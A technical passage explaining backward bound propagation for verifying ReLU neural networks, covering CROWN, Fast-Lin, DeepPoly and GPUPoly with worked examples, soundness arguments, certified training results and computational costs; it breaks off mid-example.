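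Some robustness claims limit the total size of a change instead of the change to each input. The ℓp norm of a change δ is (Σ |δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1, and the ℓp ball of radius ε contains all inputs x₀ + δ for which this norm is at most ε. With p = 2 it is the ordinary ball, and in the limit p = ∞ the norm is the largest single change, so the ball is a box. Le and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to get the closed form

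U = g₀ x₀ + r₀ + ε ‖g₀‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm of g₀, called the dual of the ℓp norm, is the largest value that g₀ δ can take when δ has an ℓp norm of at most 1. For a box, q is 1, which gives the sum of absolute coefficients above. For p = 2, q is also 2, and for p = 1, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient. The lower bound has the same form but uses −ε instead of ε, and its coefficients and constant come from the lower pass.

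In the example, g₀ = (1, −1, 0.1) and r₀ = 4.5. The upper bound over the box is 4.5 + 2.1 = 6.6. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 it is 4.5 + √2.01, or about 5.92, and over the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 it is 5.5. Both balls lie inside the box, so the lines for the box are still valid on them. A verifier that recomputed the hidden ranges for each ball could get a tighter bound.

The linear function always attains its concretized value at some input in the region, so concretizing at the input layer adds no error, and any looseness in U comes from the relaxations.

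### Why the bound is sound

The proof goes by induction from the last hidden layer to the input. The claim at layer k is that

f(x) ≤ g_k h_k(x) + r_k for every x in the region.

At layer K the two sides are equal. Now suppose that the claim holds at layer k, and take any input x in the region. Since the intermediate bounds are sound, the pre-activation of neuron i at this input lies in the interval for which the verifier drew the two lines. Therefore

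α_{k,i} z_{k,i}(x) ≤ h_{k,i}(x) ≤ p_{k,i} z_{k,i}(x) + q_{k,i}.

Multiplying by g_{k,i} preserves these inequalities if the coefficient is positive and reverses them if it is negative. In both cases, the rule for v_{k,i} gives an upper bound on g_{k,i} h_{k,i}(x). Summing these bounds over the neurons gives a bound in terms of z_k(x), and substituting z_k(x) = W_k h_{k−1}(x) + d_k gives the claim at layer k − 1. At layer 0, h₀(x) = x, so the maximum of g₀ x + r₀ over the region is an upper bound on f.

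The argument requires only that the lines enclose the activation function over an interval containing every possible input. If the interval is too narrow, the output bound can be wrong. For example, if a bug gave a − b the range [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2], the upper line for y₁ would become (a − b + 1)/2. At a = 1 and b = −1, this line equals 1.5, but y₁ is 2. The output bound would fall to 5.6, although the network can output 6.

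### Bounds for the hidden neurons come first

Before starting from the output, the verifier must compute lower and upper bounds on every hidden pre-activation. It uses the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron as the output. For neuron i of layer k, the starting row is row i of W_k and the starting constant is the neuron's bias. One pass gives the upper bound and another gives the lower bound.

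The verifier has to bound the layers in order, starting with the first. No ReLU comes before the first layer's pre-activations, so concretizing them directly gives their exact ranges. These ranges determine the first layer's lines, which are needed to bound the second layer. The second layer's ranges determine its lines, and so on to the output. Each layer's ranges are sound if all the earlier ones are, so induction over the layers completes the soundness proof.

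In the example, the verifier finds a lower bound on s₁ = −y₀ + y₁ + y₂ by replacing y₀, which has a negative coefficient, with its upper line. It replaces y₁ and y₂, which have positive coefficients, with their lower lines, which are the constant 0 because the lower slopes are zero. This gives s₁ ≥ −0.5a − 0.5b − 1 ≥ −2. Forward propagation gives the same linear bound, because only one layer of ReLUs separates s₁ from the input. The two methods can first differ at the next layer, which in this network is the output.

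Fast-Lin, the verifier introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), avoids part of this repeated work by storing the product of each weight matrix with the previous layer's slopes and reusing that product to bound later layers. Most of the computation still goes into the intermediate bounds, because a large network has far more hidden neurons than outputs.

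The nesting also makes it harder to find the largest ε for which a classifier is provably robust around an image, which is a common use of these bounds. The closed form is linear in ε only if g₀ and r₀ are fixed, but a larger ε widens the hidden ranges, which changes the lines and hence g₀ and r₀. Since no simple formula gives the largest ε, Fast-Lin and CROWN use binary search and recompute all the bounds for each ε tested.

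### How looser expressions give a tighter number

During back-substitution, each time the verifier replaces a ReLU by a line, the expression for the upper bound rises or stays the same, and no later step lowers it. Even so, the final number in the example is lower than the one the verifier would get by stopping at once. The following table gives each expression's value at the input a = b = c = 0, where the true output is 0, and its largest value over the ranges of the variables it contains.

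| Expression | Value at a = b = c = 0 | Largest value over the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s₀) + ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂) | 0 | 8 |
| s₀ + 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 2.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 2y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| a − b + 0.1c + 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The expressions in the middle two rows are equal for every input, but their concretized values differ by 1.4. The expression in s₀, s₁ and s₂ reaches 8 only when they equal 3, 3 and 2. No input produces these values together, because s₁ and s₂ would require different values of y₂. Concretizing at a hidden layer treats that layer's ranges as a box and includes every combination in it, even those no input can produce. Writing the expression in terms of y₁ and y₂ removes this conflict.

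The last substitution raises the expression by 2.1 at the origin but does not raise its maximum, because an upper line meets the ReLU at the top of its range, where this maximum lies. Zelazny and colleagues describe the whole process as a trade-off in which the expressions get looser but the verifier can concretize them over more exact domains.

Backward substitution can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, as it did earlier for the lower bound on s₀, where sloping lower lines gave −1 and plain intervals gave 0. Every expression in the chain is sound, so a verifier can concretize at each layer and keep the tightest bound.

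### Four methods with one recursion

Several groups derived this procedure in different ways. Wong and Kolter (2017) derived it from linear programming in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. When the triangle relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU, finding the lowest possible margin becomes a linear program, but a standard solver takes too long to solve one for every image and rival label. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a lower bound on the first problem's minimum. A verifier can therefore pick a permitted choice instead of running the solver.

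Wong and Kolter showed that those choices have the form of a network run backward. A vector starts at the output and passes through the transposed weight matrices. Each unstable ReLU multiplies the corresponding entry by u/(u − l) or by a free variable between 0 and 1, depending on the entry's sign. Apart from a difference in sign convention, the vector is the row of coefficients g_k in the lower-bound recursion, and the free variable is the lower slope α. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) for every unstable ReLU instead of optimizing it.

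Fast-Lin uses the same slope but doesn't derive it from a linear program. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines mainly because equal slopes require less computation. Each coefficient is multiplied by the same slope whatever its sign, so the upper and lower bounds share one coefficient matrix and differ only in their constants. Weng and colleagues point out that their procedure for bounding a layer coincides with Wong and Kolter's, although the derivations differ.

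CROWN lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. It sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the line αz and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − α)u²/2 on the positive side. The total area is linear in α, so it is smallest at 0 or 1.

DeepPoly belongs to abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that computes with descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. For each neuron, it stores two concrete bounds and two linear expressions that bound the neuron in terms of earlier neurons, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes. For an affine neuron, both expressions are the weighted sum itself. To find a concrete bound, DeepPoly works backward layer by layer, replacing each neuron with its lower or upper expression, depending on the sign of the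 neuron's coefficient, until only inputs are left. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this process step by step.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts these methods into one framework. Once each activation has exactly one upper and one lower line, back-substitution is a greedy way to bound the relaxed problem. At each neuron, it takes the worse line for the current coefficient without regard to the other neurons. Solving the dual greedily leads to the same recursion. With α = u/(u − l), this recursion reproduces Fast-Lin, and with CROWN's rule it reproduces CROWN. DeepPoly uses the same area-minimizing strategy as CROWN. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) also describes DeepPoly's back-substitution as an approximate,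 greedy solution of linear programs. The framework also implies a limit on how tight these methods' bounds can be, however well they choose their lines.

The choice of lines can greatly affect the bounds. In the running example, the three first-layer ranges are symmetric around zero, so Fast-Lin's slope is ½ for each. The two areas that CROWN compares are equal, and in a tie its rule gives a slope of 1. Using each choice throughout the procedure, including for the hidden ranges, gives the following bounds.

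| Lower slope in the first layer | Range of s₀ | Range of s₁ | Range of s₂ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the calculation above | [0, 3] | [−2, 3] | [−3, 2] | 6.6 |
| ½ (Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin) | [−1, 3] | [−2.5, 3] | [−3, 2.5] | about 7.07 |
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | [−2, 3] | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] | 8.4 |

Most of the loss in precision comes from the hidden ranges. With the ranges in the top row, the output bound has no negative coefficients, so the lower lines would not affect the final pass. With slopes of 1, the verifier can no longer prove that the ReLU on s₀ is always on, and the wider ranges of s₁ and s₂ raise their upper lines.

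DeepZ also gave 7.07, because it uses the same parallel lines and its shared error terms preserve the same cancellations.

CROWN's rule can do badly in a case like the table's because it is applied to each neuron separately, without accounting for how later layers use that neuron. But in the experiments in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, it consistently beat Fast-Lin's rule on large networks. For a four-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, it raised the average provable ε from 0.00823 to 0.00997 when each pixel could change independently. For a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs, the gain was 26%.

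Even with a good choice of lines, the bounds may be far from the exact values. On a digit classifier with three layers of 20 neurons, small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, Weng and colleagues found an average provable ε of 0.0229, while the exact average was 0.0682. The gap also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter tested two digit classifiers with pixel changes of up to 0.1. For the ordinary one, a strong attack succeeded on 81.68% of test images, and the procedure could not certify any image. For the other, which they trained to have good provable bounds, the attack reached an error rate of 4.11%, and the bounds proved that no attack could exceed 5.82%.

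### How it differs from gradient backpropagation

Backward bound propagation resembles backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient of a network's loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce). Both start at the output and multiply by the weight matrices in reverse order, and Wong and Kolter call their dual network almost identical to backpropagation. If every ReLU is stable over the region, the coefficients g₀ are exactly the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

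Back-substitution differs from backpropagation at an unstable ReLU. Backpropagation works at a single input, where the ReLU is either on or off, so it multiplies by 1 or 0. Back-substitution has to cover a whole region of inputs, so it multiplies by the slope of a line that bounds the ReLU throughout that region. The sign of the coefficient determines which line it uses. Back-substitution also carries a constant term, which a gradient does not have.

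The example shows that a gradient cannot replace a bound. At a = 0.9, b = −0.5 and c = 0.2, all six ReLUs are on, and the output near that point equals 2a − 4b. This function is not an upper bound, because at a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0 it equals −6 while the network outputs 0. It is not a lower bound either, because at a = b = −1 and c = 0 it equals 2 while the network again outputs 0. The back-substituted function a − b + 0.1c + 4.5 fits less well near the chosen point, but it stays above the output everywhere in the box.

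Backpropagation gets the derivatives for every weight in the network from one backward pass that starts at the loss. Back-substitution needs no loss function and changes no weights, but it has to start again from every hidden layer, because each neuron there needs its own bounds. Wong and Kolter combined the two algorithms. Their bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so they defined a loss on the bounds and trained the network by ordinary backpropagation through the entire bounding procedure.

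## Why backward bounds are usually tighter, and when they are not

Each of the three methods has now given an upper bound for the same example network, whose output never exceeds 6.

| Method | Upper bound | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 9 | 3 |
| Linear functions carried forward | 8 | 2 |
| Back-substitution | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows use the same hidden ranges and lines, so the difference of 1.4 between them comes entirely from the order of the verifier's steps.

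### Adding up a neuron's effects before bounding it

The forward method uses the upper function of y₀ in s₀ and the lower function in s₁ and s₂. Its final expression therefore uses a high value for y₀ in one place and a low value in two others, although y₀ has only one value for each input.

Back-substitution first adds up the coefficients of y₀ (1, −0.6 and −0.4), which sum to zero. It therefore never replaces y₀ with a line, so the relaxation of y₀ adds no error. In general, back-substitution chooses between a neuron's upper and lower line only after computing the neuron's total effect on the output.

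A short formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose that a neuron's positive effects on the output add up to P and its negative effects to −N. Let U(x) and L(x) be the neuron's upper and lower linear functions of the input. The forward method adds P·U(x) − N·L(x) to the output's upper function. The backward method adds (P − N)·U(x) if P ≥ N, and (P − N)·L(x) otherwise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

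min(P, N) · (U(x) − L(x)),

which is never negative. For y₀, P and N are both 1, and the lines are 0.5a + 0.5b + 1 and 0. At a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, where both output bounds reach their maximum, the formula gives 1. For y₂, P is 0.6, N is 0.4 and the lines are 1 apart at that point, so the gain is 0.4. For y₁, all effects are positive and there is no gain. The total is 1.4, the whole difference between 8 and 6.6.

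The gain depends on neurons having effects of both signs. If every weight after the first hidden layer were non-negative, the forward and backward methods would give the same upper bound from the same lines.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of methods ranging from the forward method, which substitutes back one layer, to CROWN, which substitutes all the way back. The verifier substitutes backward through a fixed number of layers, then inserts the linear functions of the input already computed for the layer it has reached. If the lines stay the same and none of them slopes downward, the formula above applies at every layer, so each extra layer of substitution lowers the upper function or leaves it unchanged.

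With the interval ranges, the zonotope calculation also reached 6.6, because its shared error terms allow the same cancellation. This works only if the verifier can still identify which terms come from the same neuron when it combines the expressions.

Cancellation cannot remove the error of a line that the verifier does use. At a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, the true value of s₂ is 1, but the upper line for its ReLU gives 1.6, which accounts for the remaining 0.6.

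### When intervals give a better bound

For a network consisting of a single ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 2], interval arithmetic gives the exact lower bound of 0, while CROWN gives a looser bound of −1. Because the input's upper limit is larger in magnitude than its lower limit, CROWN's rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1, which makes that line x itself.

The area that the rule minimizes measures the average looseness over the whole interval, while the bound depends on the line's lowest point.

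A slope of 1 sometimes gives a tighter bound than a slope of 0. For example, the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) has a true minimum of −1 on the same interval. The second ReLU is always active there, so it equals x + 1. If the lower bound on the first ReLU has slope 1, the output's lower bound is x − (x + 1) = −1, which is exact. With slope 0, it is −(x + 1), which falls to −3, the same as the interval bound. The best slope for a neuron therefore depends on how later layers use its output.

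Under CROWN's rule, a tighter range for a hidden neuron can even produce a looser bound. Suppose that a pre-activation's exact range is [−1, 1.2], but a loose method gives [−1.5, 1.2]. The rule gives a slope of 0 and a lower bound of 0 on the ReLU for the loose range, but a slope of 1 and a lower bound of −1 for the exact range.

Verifiers can avoid much of this loss by keeping the tightest bounds from several methods. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) builds this step into a general algorithm for linear bounds.

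In the running example, this reverses the loosening caused by CROWN's rule. With slopes of 1 throughout, back-substitution alone gave an upper bound of 8.4. If the verifier also runs interval propagation and keeps the tighter bound at each end, the ranges of s₀, s₁ and s₂ return to [0, 3], [−2, 3] and [−3, 2], and the output bound returns to 6.6 with the same slopes.

A verifier can also look for a tighter bound during the backward pass. The blog post *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification* reports that DeepPoly's code concretizes at each layer it passes, while CROWN's code concretizes only at the input. It also reports that the extra concretizations help in some cases, such as when a max-pooling layer directly follows a ReLU.

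### Which orderings have a proof

The same post says that no formal proof ranks the methods by tightness. This is too strong, because Lyu and colleagues prove a ranking under one important condition: the lower line of every unstable ReLU must have a slope of 0. Their ranking includes two hybrids that compute the hidden ranges by a forward method and then make a single backward pass from the output. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden ranges from intervals, and CROWN-LBP takes them from forward linear bounds. From loosest to tightest, the order is:

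1. interval bound propagation;
2. forward linear bounds and CROWN-IBP, with no fixed order between them;
3. CROWN-LBP;
4. CROWN, which also bounds the hidden neurons backward.

Each method is at least as tight as those on the lines above it, and sometimes they tie. In the running example, CROWN-IBP already gives 6.6 because the interval ranges of s₁ and s₂ are exact, and the range [0, 4] for s₀ is tight enough to show that its ReLU is always on.

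The condition on the slope matters because interval propagation is a special case of CROWN that uses horizontal lines. For an unstable ReLU, these lines have heights of 0 and u. With a lower slope of 0, the lower line is the same as the interval method's and the sloping upper line is never above u on the interval, so both lines are at least as tight as the horizontal ones. A positive lower slope breaks this guarantee because the lower line drops below 0 when the pre-activation is negative.

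Comparing forward and backward bounds requires weaker assumptions. The formula for the gain holds for any lower slopes between 0 and 1, provided that both methods use the same lines. In practice, the two methods may compute different hidden ranges and therefore use different lines. If the slope rule depends on those ranges, as CROWN's does, we can no longer tell from the formula which final bound is tighter.

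For verifiers that use CROWN's rule, it is therefore an observation about typical networks, and not a proven result, that backward bounds are often tighter than intervals. On a normally trained digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's rule usually gave tighter bounds than a slope of 0, although only the slope of 0 is proven to give bounds at least as tight as intervals.

### Measurements on trained networks

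Few studies measure all three methods on the same network. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, compared them on a fully connected digit classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5. They took the highest upper bound among the rival labels, subtracted the lower bound for the predicted label, and averaged the result over images. Lower scores mean tighter bounds, and a score of zero or less for an image would prove that its label cannot change.

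| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 |
| Forward linear bounds | 2.66 |
| Backward linear bounds | 2.36 |
| All three combined | 1.55 |

Forward bounds captured 1.92 of the 2.22 improvement over intervals. Combining all three methods improved on backward bounds alone by another 0.81, which would have been impossible if the backward bounds had been the tightest at every neuron. These figures come from one network at one large radius, and the true average is unknown, so they do not measure how much looseness remained.

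A 2026 study by Le and colleagues compares intervals with back-substitution on a very different task, verifying a decoder network that rebuilds an image from noisy radio symbols. The verifier must prove that the average error per pixel stays below a threshold for all noise in a given region. The thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase could be wrong by up to 10 degrees.

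On the largest decoder, which has five layers and about 143,000 parameters, DeepPoly proved 211 of 700 claims, and optimizing the lower slopes did not increase that number. Interval propagation proved none. Le and colleagues did not test forward linear bounds, so the result doesn't show whether a forward method would have been enough.

The results depend heavily on how the network was trained. The decoder behind the 211 proofs had extra training with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Without this training, DeepPoly proved none of the claims either. In a separate test without phase errors, DeepPoly's upper bound on the average error of the decoder without extra training was above 1 at every noise level, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. With the extra training, the bound fell to 0.08 at the lowest noise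 level.

On some networks, linear bounds are far looser than interval bounds. Lyu and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour photographs to have good interval bounds, then verified it while allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the average lower bound on the margin between the correct label and the other labels. The verified error is the share of images for which the method could not prove that the label stays correct.

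| Method | Margin with CROWN's slopes | Verified error | Margin with slope 0 | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | −12.016 | 85.66% | 2.152 | 70.01% |
| Forward linear bounds | −245,860 | 100% | 2.128 | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | −151,630 | 99.99% | 2.152 | 69.98% |

With CROWN's slopes, the linear bounds become very loose. The two worst results in the table come from methods that use linear bounds for both the hidden neurons and the output, which suggests that errors in the hidden ranges build up from layer to layer. With a slope of 0, every linear method gives slightly tighter bounds than intervals, consistent with the proof. CROWN itself is missing from the table because it needed more memory than the graphics card had.

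The gains are small because intervals lose little precision on this network. Interval training had turned off most of its ReLUs for every input in the region. All the methods bound the output of such a ReLU at exactly 0, so tighter lines cannot improve the bound. In an ordinarily trained network, Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the ReLUs were unstable, and the linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than the interval bounds.

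### Why loose bounds can train better networks

This last network suggests a reason not to judge bounds by tightness alone. Certified training includes such a bound in the loss. Lyu and colleagues note that training with intervals produced networks with better guarantees than earlier methods based on linear relaxations, even though one would expect a tighter bound to give a better network.

Training is part of the explanation, because it changes the network to suit the bound. For a fixed network, a looser method can't prove more claims than one that is always tighter. During training, however, the optimizer can move towards networks on which the loose method is accurate. One way to do this is to turn ReLUs off, which stops changes in the input from spreading but also makes the network less accurate. An interval-trained classifier with the same architecture as the one in the table mislabelled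 58.43% of unaltered photographs.

That explains why interval training can work, but not why a tighter bound should do worse as a training loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) points to two other properties of a bound, continuity (whether it changes without jumps as the weights change) and sensitivity (how much it changes when the weights change slightly). Training relies on gradients, which describe the loss only near the current weights, so jumps and high sensitivity make a loss hard to minimize.

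The running example is exactly at such a jump, because CROWN's rule has a tie in the first layer. If each first-layer bias falls from 0 to −0.001, the lower ends of the ranges become slightly larger in magnitude than the upper ends. The rule then switches all three slopes from 1 to 0, and the bound drops from 8.4 to about 6.6. The gradient on either side does not indicate the jump. The same change in bias moves the interval bound only from 9 to about 8.995.

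Even with the slope fixed at 0, the lower line still jumps from 0 to z when a ReLU becomes always on. The slope u/(u − l) used by Fast-Lin changes continuously, but back-substitution with it can still be sensitive to weight changes, because the hidden ranges determine the slopes and the slopes of successive layers multiply. A change in one early weight can therefore affect the output bound both directly and through the slopes of every later layer. Interval propagation has no such slopes, and each layer's interval depends only on that layer's weights and biases and the preceding interval.

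Tighter bounds can still help at the start of training, when intervals are so loose that they can make training unstable. Lyu and colleagues describe a remedy that starts with CROWN-IBP bounds in the loss and gradually replaces them with interval bounds. On the photograph classifier, this reduced the verified error from 70.81% to 66.94% for changes of up to 8/255, and from 55.19% to 46.03% for changes of up to 2/255. Intervals gave the final guarantees in all four cases, so the improvement came from the training.

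The activation function also affects how much a tighter verifier can reduce the verified error after training. Lyu and colleagues trained a version with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. For changes of up to 2/255, the verified error was 52.02% with interval bounds and 47.26% with CROWN-LBP. At 8/255, CROWN-LBP reduced it only from 69.05% to 68.45%.

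By 2022, the best training method depended on the size of the region. De Palma and colleagues report that training directly on a bound worked best for large changes, but that the resulting networks typically gained little from a tighter verifier. For small changes, their hybrid method trains on adversarial examples from regions larger than the one to be verified, and uses intervals only for its penalty on triangle areas. A complete verifier that uses backward bounds then verifies the network. On photographs with changes of up to 2/255, this method averaged 61.97% verified accuracy and 78.19% ordinary accuracy.

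For comparison, the CROWN-IBP schedule reached 53.97% verified accuracy and 71.52% ordinary accuracy at that radius. The two results come from different networks and verifiers, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of training. Le and colleagues (2026) also separate training from verification. They train with a penalty on a product of layer-by-layer Lipschitz constants, without propagating any bounds, and produce all of their proofs by back-substitution.

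## What backward propagation costs

Back-substitution takes far more computation than the forward methods, because the verifier has to start it again from every hidden layer. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, interval arithmetic needs about 20 million multiplications, while back-substitution needs about 45 billion for the upper bounds alone. Nearly all of that computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons, so attempts to reduce it focus there.

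### Counting the multiplications

For a network with d inputs and L affine layers, each with N outputs, we count only the matrix products, because multiplying coefficients by the slopes of the ReLU lines takes much less work.

Interval propagation multiplies each weight matrix by one vector of centres and one of radii. Each product takes N² multiplications if d is about N, so the total is about 2LN².

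Forward symbolic propagation stores d coefficients per neuron for each bound, upper and lower. The verifier computes the next layer's upper functions by multiplying an N × N weight matrix by an N × d matrix of coefficients, which takes N²d multiplications. The first layer needs no product, since its coefficients are its weights. Computing only the upper or only the lower bounds therefore takes (L − 1)N²d multiplications.

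In the backward method, the verifier starts at layer k with one row of coefficients per neuron, which together form the N × N matrix W_k. It then multiplies these rows by the k − 1 weight matrices of the earlier layers. If d equals N, each of those products takes N³ multiplications, so the total for one side is

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) N³ = ½L(L − 1)N³,

which is of order L²N³. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* gives the same order for DeepPoly. The square of the depth also appears in the analysis by Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, who add that back-substitution is still much cheaper than a standard linear programming solver.

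| Method | Multiplications | With L = 10 and N = d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, both sides | 2LN² | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Forward linear bounds, one side | (L − 1)N²d | 9 × 10⁹ |
| Backward bounds for all layers, one side | ½L(L − 1)N³ | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |

When d differs from N, only the last product for each layer changes, from N³ to N²d multiplications. The backward total becomes (L − 1)N²d + ½(L − 1)(L − 2)N³. The first term is the forward method's total, so bounding every layer backward always takes at least as many multiplications as bounding every layer forward. The ratio of backward to forward multiplications is largest when there are few inputs. For example, a claim about changes in an image's brightness can have a single input, the amount by which the brightness changes. With d = 1, the forward method needs about 9 × 10⁶ multiplications per side and the backward method about 3.6 × 10¹⁰,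 or 4,000 times as many.

Bounding the output accounts for little of this computation. Suppose the tenth layer has ten outputs instead of 1,000, and d is again 1,000. The final pass then multiplies ten rows by nine matrices, which takes 10 × 9 × 10⁶ = 9 × 10⁷ multiplications. Bounding the nine hidden layers takes 3.6 × 10¹⁰, more than 99% of the total.

Fast-Lin can reuse the products from one layer for the next, but a verifier whose upper and lower lines have different slopes cannot, because two target neurons may need different lines at the same ReLU.

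### Memory in convolutional networks

In the ten-layer example, the coefficients for one layer form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which takes 4 megabytes in single precision. Image classifiers typically use convolutional layers, which can be much wider. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the layer before it, and many neurons share the same weights. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 neurons, but it needs only 36,864 weights if it uses 3 × 3 patches of a layer of the same size. The full coefficient matrix between two such layers has about 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 gigabytes, which would not fit on the 16-gigabyte graphics card used in the experiments of *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

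Most entries of that matrix are zero. GPUPoly, the verifier which that paper introduces, works out in advance which ones can be nonzero. If an expression covers a patch w neurons wide in one layer, it covers a patch of width

(w − 1)s + f

in the layer before, where f is the width of the filter and s the step between neighbouring patches. With f = 3 and s = 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on. A neuron's expression therefore starts with 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 coefficients instead of 65,536, and has 1,600 after the next substitution. GPUPoly packs these coefficients into small dense matrices, which a graphics card can multiply quickly. The saving shrinks as the patch grows, and after 16 such layers the patch covers the whole 32 × 32 image.

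General-purpose tensor libraries did not exploit this pattern, and implementations built on them ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons. If even the packed matrix is too large, GPUPoly processes its rows in batches, which reduces peak memory but not the number of multiplications. GPUPoly also protects its proofs from rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic.

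### Running times in 2021

DeepPoly's original software ran on ordinary processors. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) tested it on a 24-core machine with ResNet18, an 18-layer network with 558,000 neurons that classifies colour photographs. One image took about 41 hours when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and another run with changes of up to 0.002 took about 29 hours.

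On a ResNet18 of the same size, trained with the same method (DiffAI) and verified for the same pixel changes of 8/255, GPUPoly had a median time of 16.9 milliseconds. The graphics card explains only part of the difference. DiffAI training also leaves few ReLUs unstable, and GPUPoly skips most of the work for stable ones. On a ResNet18 trained on adversarial examples, GPUPoly's median was 397 seconds, even though the pixels could change by only 1/500.

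In direct tests on smaller networks, GPUPoly and DeepPoly proved the same number of claims. On a normally trained digit classifier with 88,000 neurons, the median time fell from 271 seconds with DeepPoly to 0.27 seconds with GPUPoly, a factor of about 1,000. On a DiffAI-trained photograph classifier with 230,000 neurons, it fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000. The medians overstate GPUPoly's speed on the DiffAI networks, because it took orders of magnitude longer on a minority of images, where it could skip little of the computation.

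### Cheaper ranges for the hidden neurons

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which avoids most of the computation by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and substituting backward only from the output. In the ten-layer example with ten outputs, computing the intervals and then either the lower or the upper output bounds takes about 1.1 × 10⁸ multiplications, around 330 times fewer than a full backward computation.

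The precision lost this way depends on the network. In GPUPoly's evaluation on three normally trained classifiers, CROWN-IBP proved none of the 25,352 robustness claims, while full back-substitution proved 20,695. On a digit classifier trained with CROWN-IBP, the results were nearly equal: CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 of 9,820 claims and full back-substitution proved 9,338. CROWN-IBP took well under a millisecond per image on all these networks.

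Earlier work had tested CROWN only on small fully connected networks, with at most several thousand neurons per hidden layer, so Lyu and colleagues developed CROWN-LBP, which uses forward linear bounds for the hidden ranges. They state that the computation and memory of forward linear bounds grow linearly with network size. For the convolutional layer with 65,536 neurons and a photograph with 3,072 input values, the forward coefficients take up about 0.8 gigabytes per side, compared with 17 gigabytes for the full backward matrix.

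A verifier that splits a problem into many cases can also compute the ranges of the hidden neurons once and reuse them. De Palma and colleagues never update these ranges after a split. The old ranges remain sound because each case covers only part of the original problem, but they may be looser than ranges computed for each case separately.

### Stopping early and summarizing blocks

Shortening each backward pass also reduces computation. The verifier substitutes through at most τ layers, then concretizes over the numeric ranges of the layer it has reached. The number of matrix products then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. With τ = 3, a ten-layer network needs 24 products per side instead of 45, and a 100-layer network needs 294 instead of 4,950. But the verifier ignores relationships between neurons that arise further back.

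*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* measures this trade-off by running DeepPoly with different stopping points on 32 networks. On normally trained networks, precision generally kept improving as the verifier substituted through more layers. On networks trained on adversarial examples, precision improved at first and then levelled off, so the remaining substitutions only added running time. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that the precision gains shrink as substitution reaches earlier layers.

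Zhong and colleagues' verifier, BBPoly, divides the network into blocks, typically of three affine layers. After analysing a block, it stores linear bounds on the block's last layer in terms of its first. Later back-substitutions use these bounds to cross the whole block in one step. BBPoly can also delete the expressions for the layers inside the block, which saves memory.

Using a summary can loosen the bounds, as a small example from their paper shows. Let a and b lie in [−1, 1], and let p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b). The output is

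1 + ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q).

The ReLU on p + q is always on, and p − q has the range [−2, 2], so its upper line is ½(p − q) + 1. Together they give

output ≤ 1.5p + 0.5q + 2.

If the verifier now replaces p and q with their upper lines, (a + b)/2 + 1 and (a − b)/2 + 1, it gets a + 0.5b + 4, which is at most 5.5. With a summary, it has already bounded p + q and p − q separately in terms of a and b:

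p + q ≤ a + 2 and p − q ≤ −0.5a + 1.5b + 1.

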